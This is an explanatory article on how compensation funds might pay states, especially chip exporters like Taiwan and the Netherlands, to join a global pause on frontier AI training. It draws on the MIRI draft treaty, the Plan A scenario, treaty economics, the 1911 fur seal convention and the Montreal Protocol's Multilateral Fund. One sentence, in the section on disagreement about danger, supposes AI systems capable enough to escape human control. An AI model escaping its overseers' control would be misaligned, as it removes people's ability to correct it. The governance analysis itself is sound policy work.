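# Compensation funds for states bearing the costs of a global AI pause

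## What an AI pause would ask of states, and what has been offered in return

An AI pause is an internationally agreed halt to training AI systems above a set limit. The limit applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the training that produces them. Existing systems would normally stay in use. Frontier training needs very large amounts of compute, which here means both the specialised chips that train and run AI and the calculations they perform. Detailed plans for a pause therefore rely mainly on controlling chips.

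A pause would cost some states much more than others. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands sell the chips, memory and chipmaking machines that frontier AI depends on. Investors in many countries have put money into data centres, and poorer countries hope to benefit from systems that don't exist yet. A compensation fund would pay such states to join the agreement and stay in it, much as the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has paid developing countries to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. No fund of this kind exists for AI. The losses it would have to cover depend on what the pause forbids, and two published proposals are detailed enough to indicate what those losses might be.

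### The MIRI draft agreement

The stricter proposal is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the treaty's fifteen articles, with commentary on each. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join them.

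The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans using more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model, or more than 10^23 to train an existing one further. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Training below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

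This is a low ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and they count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained above that ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would stay legal, as would research on them.

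The regime would also require each state, within 120 days, to bring every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The threshold also supports the training limits by making the ban impractical to break on hardware that escapes monitoring. One H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice as many in 8-bit, so 16 of them running at half their 8-bit capacity perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 a second. At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about a week and 10^24 takes two years.

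Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and continue running existing models for customers, provided inspectors can verify what the chips are doing. If inspectors cannot do so, Article VII requires the owner to switch the chips off.

Chip factories could also keep working under supervision, but their business would probably shrink. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, could cap world production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows "modest expansion for approved applications". Article VIII restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips and into better ways of making them. Members could buy chips from one another with a presumption of approval, but any sale of chip-making equipment would need the consent of the whole Council. The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the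 halt might last decades. A state would have to give twelve months' notice to leave and, in that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a very different proposal in July 2026 called *AI 2040*, which it also calls Plan A. The proposal is a year-by-year scenario that the group offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the premise is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

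*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the sequence. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then track down existing chips (the planners think they could find 98.5%) and move them into data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models in those data centres, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling, at about the level of the most gifted humans, and set the resulting AIs to work on making later systems safe. Around 2040 they let development towards superintelligence resume.

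Plan A slows AI without shrinking the AI industry, which matters a great deal for compensation. In the scenario, millions or even billions of AIs work during the pause. According to Astral Codex Ten, their work makes the economy grow at double-digit and even triple-digit annual rates. A chip exporter might well sell more then than it does now. Small changes to the plan could reverse this. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers a version that tightly restricts the supply of compute, and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Exporters would directly bear the cost of that version.

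It is also unclear who would decide such things. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the plan, objects that the plan has plenty of detail on monitoring and mutual deterrence but no decision procedures. Without a rule for setting the ceiling or settling a disagreement about when to lift it, nobody can estimate how much a third country stands to lose.

Neither proposal was near adoption in December 2026. No pause was in force, and neither proposal works without the United States and China, which had not agreed on any limit to training. Scher and colleagues had acknowledged a year earlier that the political will for their agreement did not exist. They outlined six stages, starting with a joint declaration by the US and Chinese heads of state. The ban on large training runs takes effect only at the fourth stage.

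### Who could claim, and for what

The few exporters of chips and chip-making equipment would lose orders, because a pause would remove much of the reason to buy the newest hardware. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to fabricate those processors. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the market for the specialized memory that AI chips use.

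A pause would leave owners and financiers of compute with stranded assets, which are investments that lose value early because a rule or market change prevents their intended use. A data centre built to train frontier models would probably earn less if it were only allowed to run old ones.

Developing countries would wait longer for more capable systems and any growth and better services those systems might bring. Small states would also have to help monitor for violations. In a post on countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI expects the expense of monitoring to make small states hesitate, since it is large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence infrastructure to build on.

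Taiwan may have more to lose than any other exporter, but its diplomatic status makes ordinary treaty membership difficult. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. A similar agreement might allow inspections of Taiwan's factories. A fund that pays only member states would also need a similar arrangement to pay Taiwan.

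Whatever these claimants received would be a side payment, meaning money or another benefit that others give a state so that joining an agreement leaves it no worse off than staying out. To work out how much, a fund would need three further concepts:

- The baseline is the estimate of what would have happened without the pause.
- Incremental cost is the extra cost a state bears because it complies, net of any savings.
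- Compensable loss is the part of a state's loss that the fund's rules agree to pay for.

Suppose a country's chip makers would have sold $100 billion of AI chips next year, but under a pause they sell $60 billion and spend $25 billion less on materials, electricity and wages. The baseline is $100 billion in sales. The incremental cost is the $40 billion in lost sales minus the $25 billion in reduced spending, or $15 billion. If the fund pays only for orders that customers had signed before the pause, and those make up a third of the lost sales, the compensable loss might come to $5 billion.

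Any estimate of what a pause would cost a country depends on what would happen without one, and advocates of a pause disagree about that with most of the people who would file claims. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Alexander expects the world to grow faster under Plan A's slowdown than most AI enthusiasts expect it to grow without one. If the alternative to a pause is a race that ends in disaster, no country loses by pausing and there is nothing to compensate. A fund becomes useful when governments fear AI enough to consider signing but still expect their own country to end up worse off. Finance ministries would presumably measure that loss against ordinary forecasts of sales and growth, which don't account for extinction.

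### What the proposals offer

Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow the United States and China, partly out of a shared fear of superintelligence and partly because of the two countries' influence. For countries that hesitate, they mention "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and economic sanctions if stronger incentives are needed. MIRI's post on non-members adds that members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and that richer members would give lower-income ones technical assistance and share their costs. The founding states would do much of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive. Former AI developers would get funded placements in safer research, which would also make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

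The penalties for staying out are heavier than these rewards. Non-members could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials for the AI supply chain, and the coalition might sabotage prohibited research on their territory.

Penalties like these would leave a state that refused to sign with ageing chips it could not replace. Such a state might join without being paid, even though the pause would make it poorer than it would be if AI carried on as before. This partly explains why the drafters saw little need for a fund.

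The reasoning is much weaker for the exporters, because access to AI chips is a poor reward for places that make them. Threats are also risky, since the system of control depends on cooperation from a handful of firms, and MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands among the countries the coalition would need.

The drafters' main model is the NPT, which offers members the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology under inspection. It has 191 parties, though India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea withdrew, developed nuclear weapons and continued despite the sanctions that followed. The bargain works fairly well for countries that mainly want to use AI, but less well for those that depend on supplying it. Nuclear suppliers could keep selling reactors and fuel to members for peaceful use, whereas a cap on AI chips would reduce legitimate sales.

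The MIRI draft comes closest to compensation where it discusses chip owners. The commentary on Article V notes that the United States could use the Takings Clause of its constitution, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays the owner. An appendix describes "Storage and Compensation Programs", in which governments could buy chips outright or offer inducements, such as subsidised electricity, to owners who keep their chips but move them to monitored sites. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price to prevent secret repairs. In each case a government pays people in its own jurisdiction for hardware, so the scheme would give nothing to a country whose factories had lost their foreign orders.

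Under the draft, the members of the Executive Council would finance a common budget to pay for running the agreement. None of the fifteen articles creates a fund to compensate states.

Plan A is more generous to outsiders, at least in its later years. In Alexander's account, other countries agree to follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of future AI wealth. Alexander calls this a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI by itself. Webull, an investment platform, reports that under the plan the American government would pay about four billion adults abroad an average of $1,200 a year each, excluding China, which would have its own boom. The total of $4.8 trillion a year is conceivable only in the scenario's own economy, where, according to Webull, a dividend for American adults starts at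 $45,000 in 2032. Alexander says the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033.

This offer has two weaknesses as a way to win over reluctant states. An average amount per adult does not reflect what a country gave up by complying. The money would also come from growth that the scenario expects in the 2030s, while the chip controls begin in the late 2020s, so an exporter would have to accept its losses first and trust that it would be paid later.

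Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a fund dedicated to compensating states for an AI pause. The closest work addresses other problems. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and Manning find that the usual reasons for speeding up international access to AI's benefits are inclusive growth, technological self-determination for poorer countries and geopolitical advantage. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend in a future where AI breaks the link between work and income. Both papers are about sharing the gains from AI that goes ahead. A proposal by eva b does start from a halt. Under it, middle powers would agree to press the rest of the world to join one, but the pressure would come from export controls and import restrictions.

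## When paying states makes a treaty hold together

Since the early 1990s, economists have studied what makes countries sign treaties and stay in them, mostly treaties on pollution. They start from the fact that no court or police force can make a sovereign state join a treaty or comply with it, which would also be true of an AI pause. Barrett (1999) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that every member must find it worthwhile to stay in and comply. Side payments are one way to make it worthwhile.

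### The participation constraint

In *International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) set two tests for a group of countries considering a treaty. The group is profitable if every member does at least as well as it would with no cooperation. It is stable if no member would do better by leaving while the others carried on, and no outsider would do better by joining. Stability is usually the harder test, because a country that leaves a pollution treaty still gets the cleaner air without paying for it.

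Applied to an AI pause, the condition for state *i* to join and stay is:

Bᵢ − Cᵢ + Tᵢ ≥ Oᵢ

In the participation constraint, Bᵢ is the benefit the state expects from the pause, Cᵢ is the cost it bears, and Tᵢ is the transfer it receives, which is negative for a state that pays. Oᵢ is what the state would get by staying out while the others pause.

Transfers among members only move money around, so they add up to zero. Adding the constraint across all members therefore removes them:

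Σ(Bᵢ − Cᵢ) ≥ ΣOᵢ

Payments can satisfy every member of a treaty only if the members' combined payoff is at least the sum of what each would get by leaving. The payments can then bring each state up to its outside payoff and divide whatever is left. In *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues used a climate model and found that a coalition of all countries was not "potentially stable", meaning that transfers could not hold it together. Some smaller coalitions were potentially stable, but they could not reach the most ambitious climate targets.

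### Three invented states

Suppose a pause needs three states: a rich one that fears AI, one that exports chips, and one that develops AI but is some way behind the leaders. The figures below are in billions of dollars a year, relative to a world with no pause.

| State | Benefit | Cost | Net gain if all pause | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried payer | 100 | 30 | 70 | 20 |
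| Chip exporter | 20 | 40 | −20 | 5 |
| Trailing developer | 25 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 145 | 90 | 55 | 40 |

Without payments, only the payer wants to join. The exporter would lose 20. The developer would gain 5 from the pause but 15 from staying out and catching up. The payer can't run a useful pause alone, so there is no pause and all three get zero.

The states gain 55 in total from the treaty and would get 40 in total outside it, so payments can make the treaty hold. The exporter needs a payment of 25 and the developer needs 10. After paying both, the payer still has 35, more than the 20 it would get by staying out.

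A fund that compensated states only for their losses would pay the exporter 20 and the developer nothing, and both would stay out. The developer needs 10 because it is giving up an opportunity, even though it is better off with the pause than without one.

Suppose the exporter says its cost is 50 instead of 40, and asks for 35. The payer pays 45 in total, keeps 25 and still prefers the deal, so the exporter gains an extra 10. If the exporter claims a cost of 60, the payer would keep only 15, so it refuses and the pause collapses, although all three could have gained from it. The exporter doesn't know the payer's exact limit, and a payer that expects exaggeration may turn down an honest claim. Auditors could check lost sales against company records, but there are no records of what a state would have earned by staying out.

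The price also depends on what a state expects the others to do if it leaves. Carraro and Siniscalco normally assume that the rest keep cooperating. Some of the economists they discuss assume instead that one departure ends the whole agreement, so leaving means a return to no pause. The exporter would then need only 20 and the developer nothing. That would save the payer 15, provided the other two believed that the pause would end if either of them left.

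### Unlike states and reluctant payers

Payments do little among identical states. Either all of them would rather join, so nobody needs paying, or all would rather stay out, and none has a surplus with which to pay the others. Dong (2012) broadly agrees, concluding in the survey *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries* that payments rarely help when countries are alike but often help when they differ. However, Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, found that differences between countries had no important effect on the scope of cooperation when countries could not pay one another.

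The states affected by an AI pause differ in that some fear AI much more than others and a few earn a great deal from chips. In that respect, side payments suit a pause better than they would suit a treaty among similar economies.

The example above has a single payer, so it leaves out free-riding between donors. If five equal states were each meant to contribute 7 instead, each would have a reason to withhold its share, because the other four would rather cover the gap by paying 8.75 each than lose the pause. But if two withheld, the remaining three would each have to pay almost 12 out of a gain of 14. That would leave them with less than their outside payoff of 4, and the deal would fail. In *Modesty pays*, Finus (2004) criticises the standard models of transfers for neglecting this kind of free-riding.

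Barrett is more sceptical about payments in general. They can help states agree on how to divide the gains, but they don't force anyone to honour the agreement. Barrett finds that payments by themselves have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain when it has to rest on threats that its members would actually carry out. Barrett argues that the ozone fund moved the difficulty from cutting rich countries' emissions to making rich countries pay.

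Carraro and Siniscalco's earlier model, in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993), gives a more hopeful result. It shows that if some countries first commit to cooperating whatever happens, members can use their own gains to fund transfers that enlarge the coalition, sometimes until it includes every country. For a pause, a core of governments would have to bind themselves to keep paying before the exporters gave anything up.

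### Making it worse to stay out

Members can lower a state's payoff outside the treaty instead of raising its payoff inside. Suppose the members of the hypothetical pause refuse to trade in AI chips and services with any state that stays out. The exporter's outside payoff falls from 5 to −10 and the developer's from 15 to 5. The exporter now needs a payment of 10 and the developer needs none, so the total payment drops from 35 to 10.

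The exporter joins, but it is 10 worse off than if nobody had proposed a pause. The resentment this causes is one reason to doubt that restrictions can replace payments entirely. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Carraro and Siniscalco note that some countries would lose by imposing them. This applies strongly to chips, because a coalition that boycotted the main exporter would cut off its own supply for permitted uses.

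The effect of a restriction also depends on how many states apply it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, model an agreement whose members put tariffs on any country that does not help to supply a public good such as a stable climate. In some cases this creates a tipping point. A country does better outside the agreement while there are few members, because their tariffs cost it less than contributing would, but does better inside once there are enough. If outsiders can retaliate with their own tariffs, a tipping point is less likely in the model, and without one the threat of tariffs achieves nothing.

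Barrett and Dannenberg also tested this in a laboratory. In some groups, a single vote was enough to link trade to the public good. In others, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point. Groups with the single-vote rule tried linking more often, but they were less likely to coordinate successfully and earned less overall. The Montreal Protocol, which bans trade with non-members in the chemicals it controls, similarly required a minimum number of members before it took effect.

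A pause that started with both the United States and China might be past the tipping point for countries that buy chips, because those two countries would control most of the supply. Taiwan and the Netherlands are suppliers and could retaliate, so they are the most likely to need payment.

### The fur seal halt of 1911

Governments have paid for a similar halt before, to the hunting of northern fur seals at sea. The seals breed on a few islands, chiefly the American Pribilofs in the Bering Sea, and feed in the open ocean. Hunters on land could pick out surplus young males, but those at sea killed whatever they could reach. According to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The Fur Seals Convention* (1912), between 50 and 85% of the skins taken at sea came from females. Many of those females left a pup on shore to starve. The catch at sea fell from more than 61,000 skins in 1894 to about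 12,700 in 1911 because the seals were running out.

The United States wanted sealing at sea to end but could not impose a ban on foreign ships. *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, a 1911 editorial in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes the long negotiation that followed. Britain, acting for Canada, at first denied that sealing at sea did serious harm. It later accepted the evidence and asked for money to compensate the Canadian sealers. The United States refused to pay for the end of a business that it considered unprofitable and bound to destroy itself. Japanese ships began hunting the American herd in 1901, which made a deal with Britain alone worthless. Japan expected the same terms as Britain.

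The four powers, including Russia, settled the matter in July 1911 with the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*. They all banned their citizens from sealing at sea in the North Pacific, except for indigenous hunters in canoes. Japan and Canada gave up the most. In return, the United States and Russia each gave 15% of the skins they took on land every year to Japan and another 15% to Canada. Japan, which had a small herd of its own, gave 10% of its skins to each of the other three.

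The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each at the start. The editorial calls this "merely a loan", because the Americans could recover it by keeping some of the skins they owed. The money mattered because the United States had reserved the right to stop killing seals, in which case a 15% share of the skins would have given Britain and Japan nothing. If it did stop, it owed each country $10,000 a year, which it could also recover later in skins, with 4% interest. Congress halted sealing for five years from 1912, according to NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*. If the herd fell below 100,000, the Americans could suspend both the skin deliveries and the payments.

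The convention lasted partly because the payments came out of the gain that the halt produced, so no legislature had to find new money each year. The Fish and Wildlife Service (1941) reported that the herd had grown from about 132,000 in 1910 to more than two million, and that the United States took more than 65,000 pelts in 1940. A 15% share of that is nearly 10,000 skins, not far short of what the whole Japanese fleet had caught in 1911, and Japan no longer had to send ships.

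Force and trade restrictions supported the payments. Any of the four navies could seize an offending ship, and none of the four countries would import skins that lacked an official mark. Barrett's *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century* lists discouraging newcomers, which the import ban also did, among five reasons for the treaty's success. No party could withdraw in the first fifteen years. After that, any party could end the convention for all four with twelve months' notice, so a state could not leave and go on benefiting from the others' restraint.

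Japan gave that notice in October 1940. Grew (1940), *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, contains a translation of the Japanese note. Japan proposed a new treaty that would allow sealing at sea, end the sharing of skins and set the herd at 850,000, less than half its size at the time. In a later telegram Grew, the American ambassador, suggested that Japan might be retaliating for the end of its commercial treaty with the United States, or hoping for large profits, although American import rules would limit those. He added that Japan had sought a revision for many years. The halt's success probably contributed, since a herd of two million made hunting at sea far more tempting than the depleted herd of 1911 had.

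Some of this carries over to AI. Only a handful of states control the chip supply chain, just as only four powers mattered for the seals. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* finds that small groups deter free-riding much better than large ones. New chipmakers would also appear more slowly than new sealing ships did. China is trying to reproduce each step of the supply chain, but MIRI describes its progress as slow.

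The source of the money would be harder to replicate in an AI pause. A protected herd produced more skins every year, which the parties could count and divide. A pause would mainly produce a lower risk of catastrophe, which nobody can sell. Members might share the income from permitted uses of existing models, but that income would not necessarily grow under a strict pause.

### When states disagree about the danger

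The benefit in the participation constraint is the benefit a government believes it will get, so one government's change of mind can make the pause unaffordable. Suppose the trailing developer decides that the danger from AI is imaginary. Its benefit from the pause drops from 25 to zero. If 5 of its outside payoff of 15 came from feeling safer while others paused, that payoff drops to 10. It now needs a payment of 30 to join, up from 10. Adding the exporter's 25 brings the total to 55, but the payer can afford at most 50.

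Disagreement about AI risk does not always prevent a deal, since a worried state may be willing to pay a less worried one that has little to lose. But paying sceptical states gives governments a reason to exaggerate their scepticism.

Evidence eventually narrowed the disagreement over seals and ozone. Britain changed its view as the seal herd shrank. FAO cites a 1988 American government estimate that joining the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion, and that even acting alone would bring it $1.4 trillion. A country that expects gains that large can afford to pay others generously. Governments have no comparable estimate for AI that they all accept, and if they wait for better evidence, a pause might come too late.

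Governments that agree there is a danger may still disagree about where it begins. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of Ruhr University Bochum lecture slides on Barrett's later work, explains that states are fairly good at coordinating to avoid a catastrophe when they know its threshold. If the threshold is uncertain, each state can hope that a little more pollution will do no harm, and is again tempted to free-ride. A training limit would face the same problem, because nobody knows how capable an AI system must be to escape control.

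### A lead that money cannot match

The theory is weakest when a state thinks that staying out would give it a decisive lead over its rivals. A government that expected superintelligence to bring military dominance might not give it up for any sum. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post on how the United States could use AI's benefits in diplomacy, says ordinary benefits are unlikely to persuade China to stop its most advanced AI development. China might fear that the United States would keep the technology and break its promises. The post suggests that the United States might also have to share power, for example by giving China some control over the use of the most advanced American models.

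Promises of future payment also become less believable as one side pulls ahead. According to the same post, a country with a decisive advantage could break almost any commitment with few consequences. A rival that foresees this may refuse a deal it would otherwise want.

The outside payoffs are also hard to cover in total, because each state calculates its own on the assumption that the others pause. The United States and China could therefore both count the gain from being the only one still racing. Only one of them could get that gain, but a pause would have to produce enough to cover it twice.

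The expectation that the other side would respond could shrink that prize. If China knew that the United States would detect a violation and resume training at once, leaving would start a dangerous race instead of giving China a lead. MIRI similarly expects that states with their own hardware may abandon the agreement and race too if they doubt they can stop a violator. A pause between the two leading powers would therefore have to rest mainly on inspection and the threat of resuming training. Payments suit exporters and smaller developers better, since their reasons for staying out are largely commercial. Money may still not be enough for Taiwan, and *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests the United States could also offer it greater military protection.

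## How the Montreal Protocol's fund pays for compliance

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and aerosols. Article 5 of the treaty gave a grace period, in which use could still grow, to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person per year when the treaty took effect for them. These "Article 5 countries" had caused little of the damage, and refrigeration was only starting to spread in many of them. China and India, the two largest developing countries, did not join at first.

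### The London decision

The parties created the Multilateral Fund in London in June 1990, after the United States dropped its opposition to a new source of money. Their agreement, published by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat as *Decision II/8*, commits the fund to meeting "all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 countries, on top of any other aid they receive. The word "agreed" limits this commitment, because donors pay for a cost only after a body in which they hold half the seats accepts it.

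The parties to the Montreal Protocol set up the fund in London for three years, and *Decision IV/18* made it permanent from January 1993. The Multilateral Fund reports its first budget as $160 million, while the treaty's technical advisers report $240 million. The larger figure includes $80 million that donors offered on condition that China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

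An Executive Committee runs the fund. Under its *Terms of reference*, seven seats go to Article 5 countries and seven to the others, and each group picks its own members. The full meeting of the parties decides the overall budget, by consensus if possible. The UN Environment Programme's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), proposed the month before the London meeting, would have let two-thirds of the parties adopt a budget if consensus failed. Article 5 countries now make up 144 of the 198 parties, so under that rule they could have set a budget for the donors to pay without the donors' agreement. The London text also requires a majority within each group. As of July 2026, the parties had never voted on anything, so this safeguard had not been used.

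The Executive Committee passes money to implementing agencies, mainly the World Bank, UNEP, the UN Development Programme and the UN Industrial Development Organization, which carry out projects with governments and factories. A donor can also spend up to 20% of its contribution on its own projects in Article 5 countries, if those projects cover agreed incremental costs.

UNEP's draft proposed dividing the cost among rich countries according to either their use of the chemicals in 1986 or the UN scale of assessments, which divides the UN's own budget mainly by national income. The parties chose the UN scale. Because developing countries would pay nothing, the draft had to raise other countries' percentages. It kept the United States at 25%, assigned 2.5% to the European Community as an institution, and multiplied the remaining shares by about 1.14, which raised Japan's from 11.4% to 13.0%.

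### What counts as a cost

The parties also adopted an *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* that the fund may pay for. It covers makers of the chemicals, manufacturers that use them, and owners of equipment that contains them. Chemical makers can claim for converting plants, buying patents and retraining staff, and manufacturers can claim for new machinery and more expensive raw materials. The fund covers higher running costs only for a transition period.

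Under the list, assessors should also choose the cheapest effective option, deduct any savings, and check that nobody is paid twice for the same cost.

One item on the list would apply directly to an AI pause. The fund can pay for "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of factory capacity that was previously used to make a controlled chemical, provided nothing replaces it. If the owner converts the plant to make a substitute, or builds a new one, the fund pays for that instead. The list also refers to cut-off dates, and capacity built after them is excluded. This item was already in the 1990 version, and the fund has used it to pay for closing chemical plants, especially in China.

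Under the list, assessors choosing between options are to consider how a country can avoid "deindustrialization and loss of export revenues", but none of the categories of payment covers export orders already lost. Under the same rules, a chip exporter would not be compensated for lost exports, its largest loss.

### A factory conversion in numbers

Suppose a factory in an Article 5 country makes air conditioners and uses 100 tonnes of a controlled refrigerant a year. The Executive Committee has approved the government's national plan for reducing that refrigerant. An implementing agency and the factory work out the cost of switching to a substitute. The fund's secretariat reviews the claim and the Committee approves it. The agency then pays for the equipment, with the government's consent, and the factory stops using the old refrigerant.

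The sums below are invented, but they follow the fund's rules.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New machinery, safety systems and training | $900,000 |
| Extra cost of refrigerant and parts for one year | +$200,000 |
| Savings in the same year | −$50,000 |
| Net incremental cost | $1,050,000 |
| Most the fund will pay: 100,000 kg at $9 per kg | $900,000 |
| Deduction for 20% foreign ownership | −$180,000 |
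| Grant | $720,000 |

The limit of $9 per kilogram is a cost-effectiveness threshold. The Committee sets a different one for each industry so that a few expensive conversions don't use up money that could remove far more of the chemical elsewhere. Small firms get higher thresholds in some industries because a small factory spreads the price of its new machinery over fewer kilograms.

The foreign-ownership rule dates from UNEP's 1990 draft, which said that payments to private companies should take account of ownership in developed countries. Without the rule, donors could end up paying their own multinationals.

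The factory's owners must pay the remaining $330,000. "All agreed incremental costs" can therefore mean about two-thirds of the actual cost, even when nobody disputes the bills.

Paying by the kilogram works poorly for small countries. A country that uses little refrigerant still has to train technicians, license importers and check shipments, which costs nearly as much as it would in a somewhat larger country. Cuba and several island states pressed this point at talks in Bangkok in July 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties*, 2026).

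### Thirty-five years of budgets

The fund has continued past the phase-out of CFCs because their replacements also caused problems. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) deplete ozone too, though less than CFCs do. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) don't deplete ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, and the Kigali Amendment of 2016 added them to the substances the treaty controls. Some industries have therefore needed help with more than one conversion.

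By December 2025 the fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects, 87% of which were complete, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). Approvals averaged about $125 million a year and $420,000 a project. Donors agree how much the fund will get for the next three years in a negotiation called a replenishment. Before each one, the Panel, a group of experts who advise the parties, estimates what Article 5 countries will need.

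The headline budgets overstate what donors newly contribute, because each one includes money left over from before. Recent budgets and two older ones, in millions of dollars, divide as follows:

| Period | New contributions | Carried over and interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 2006–2008 | 400 | 70 | 470 |
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
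| 2024–2026 | 526 | 439 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

The fund's $965 million budget for 2024–2026 was a record, 79% above the previous one, but new contributions rose by only 11%. Much of the rest was carried over from earlier periods, including $246 million from 2018–2020 that the parties had agreed to hold back for use after 2023.

In the last hours of the 2023 meeting, some delegations slightly unsettled the compromise on the 2024–2026 budget by questioning whether contributions were binding, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *MOP35 parties adopt 1bn Multilateral Fund replenishment to implement Montreal Protocol* (2023).

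### The 2026 replenishment

In May 2026 the Panel put the fund's needs for 2027–2029 at between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion. It estimated how much of each chemical a country must cut to meet its next targets, multiplied the kilograms by a cost per kilogram, and took 15% off the manufacturing figures to account for foreign ownership. It then added the cost of running national ozone offices, checking results and administering the fund.

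The range is wide partly because of timing. The Panel offered two schedules for the HFC money, and the cheaper one for 2027–2029 defers about $270 million to the following six years. By November the Panel had revised the range to $1.23–1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported from the negotiations in Kigali.

Donors thought these figures far too high. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States asked in Bangkok for estimates based on what countries actually use. As instructed, the Panel had counted cuts from each country's official reference level, which can be well above present use. China and India, for example, already produce far less HFC than their first limits allow. Australia and the United States argued that the previous replenishment had far exceeded what recipients needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates leave large sums unspent. The American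 delegation called the Panel's scenarios "maximalist". Japan doubted that all 19 Article 5 countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it by 2029, as the Panel had assumed.

Recipients said their needs were growing. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted a replenishment that matched the Panel's estimate. Others, including Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, wanted the estimate to cover more, such as digital tools and the disposal of old refrigerants. Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, asked in Kigali for money that was "adequate and predictable".

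Early on Saturday 7 November, the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million is new and $335 million is carried over. The $360 million is the smallest new contribution, in cash terms, since the fund's first budget. The total is $535 million below the lowest estimate. The Ozone Secretariat described the package as "continued and adequate support", but many delegates said it did not reflect real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

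The donors had a reasonable case, since money equal to about a third of the last budget was left to carry over. But the needs could still be real, because most HFC plans are at an early stage and projects that start late still have to be paid for. The Panel expects needs of $1.1 to $1.3 billion for 2030–2032, and any work that countries postpone now could add to that.

A state thinking of joining an AI pause would notice that donors accepted a duty to cover all agreed costs, commissioned an expert estimate of those costs, and then provided little more than half of the lowest figure. A refrigerant project can often wait three years for the next replenishment, but a chip exporter would need to be paid while its factories stood idle.

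### How much credit the fund deserves

Every country belongs to the Protocol, and together they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The *Replenishment Report* (2023) by IGSD, an institute that campaigns for faster cuts, estimates that the Protocol has prevented 1°C of warming for less than ten cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Those results include cuts that rich countries made at their own expense, so the fund is responsible for only part of them.

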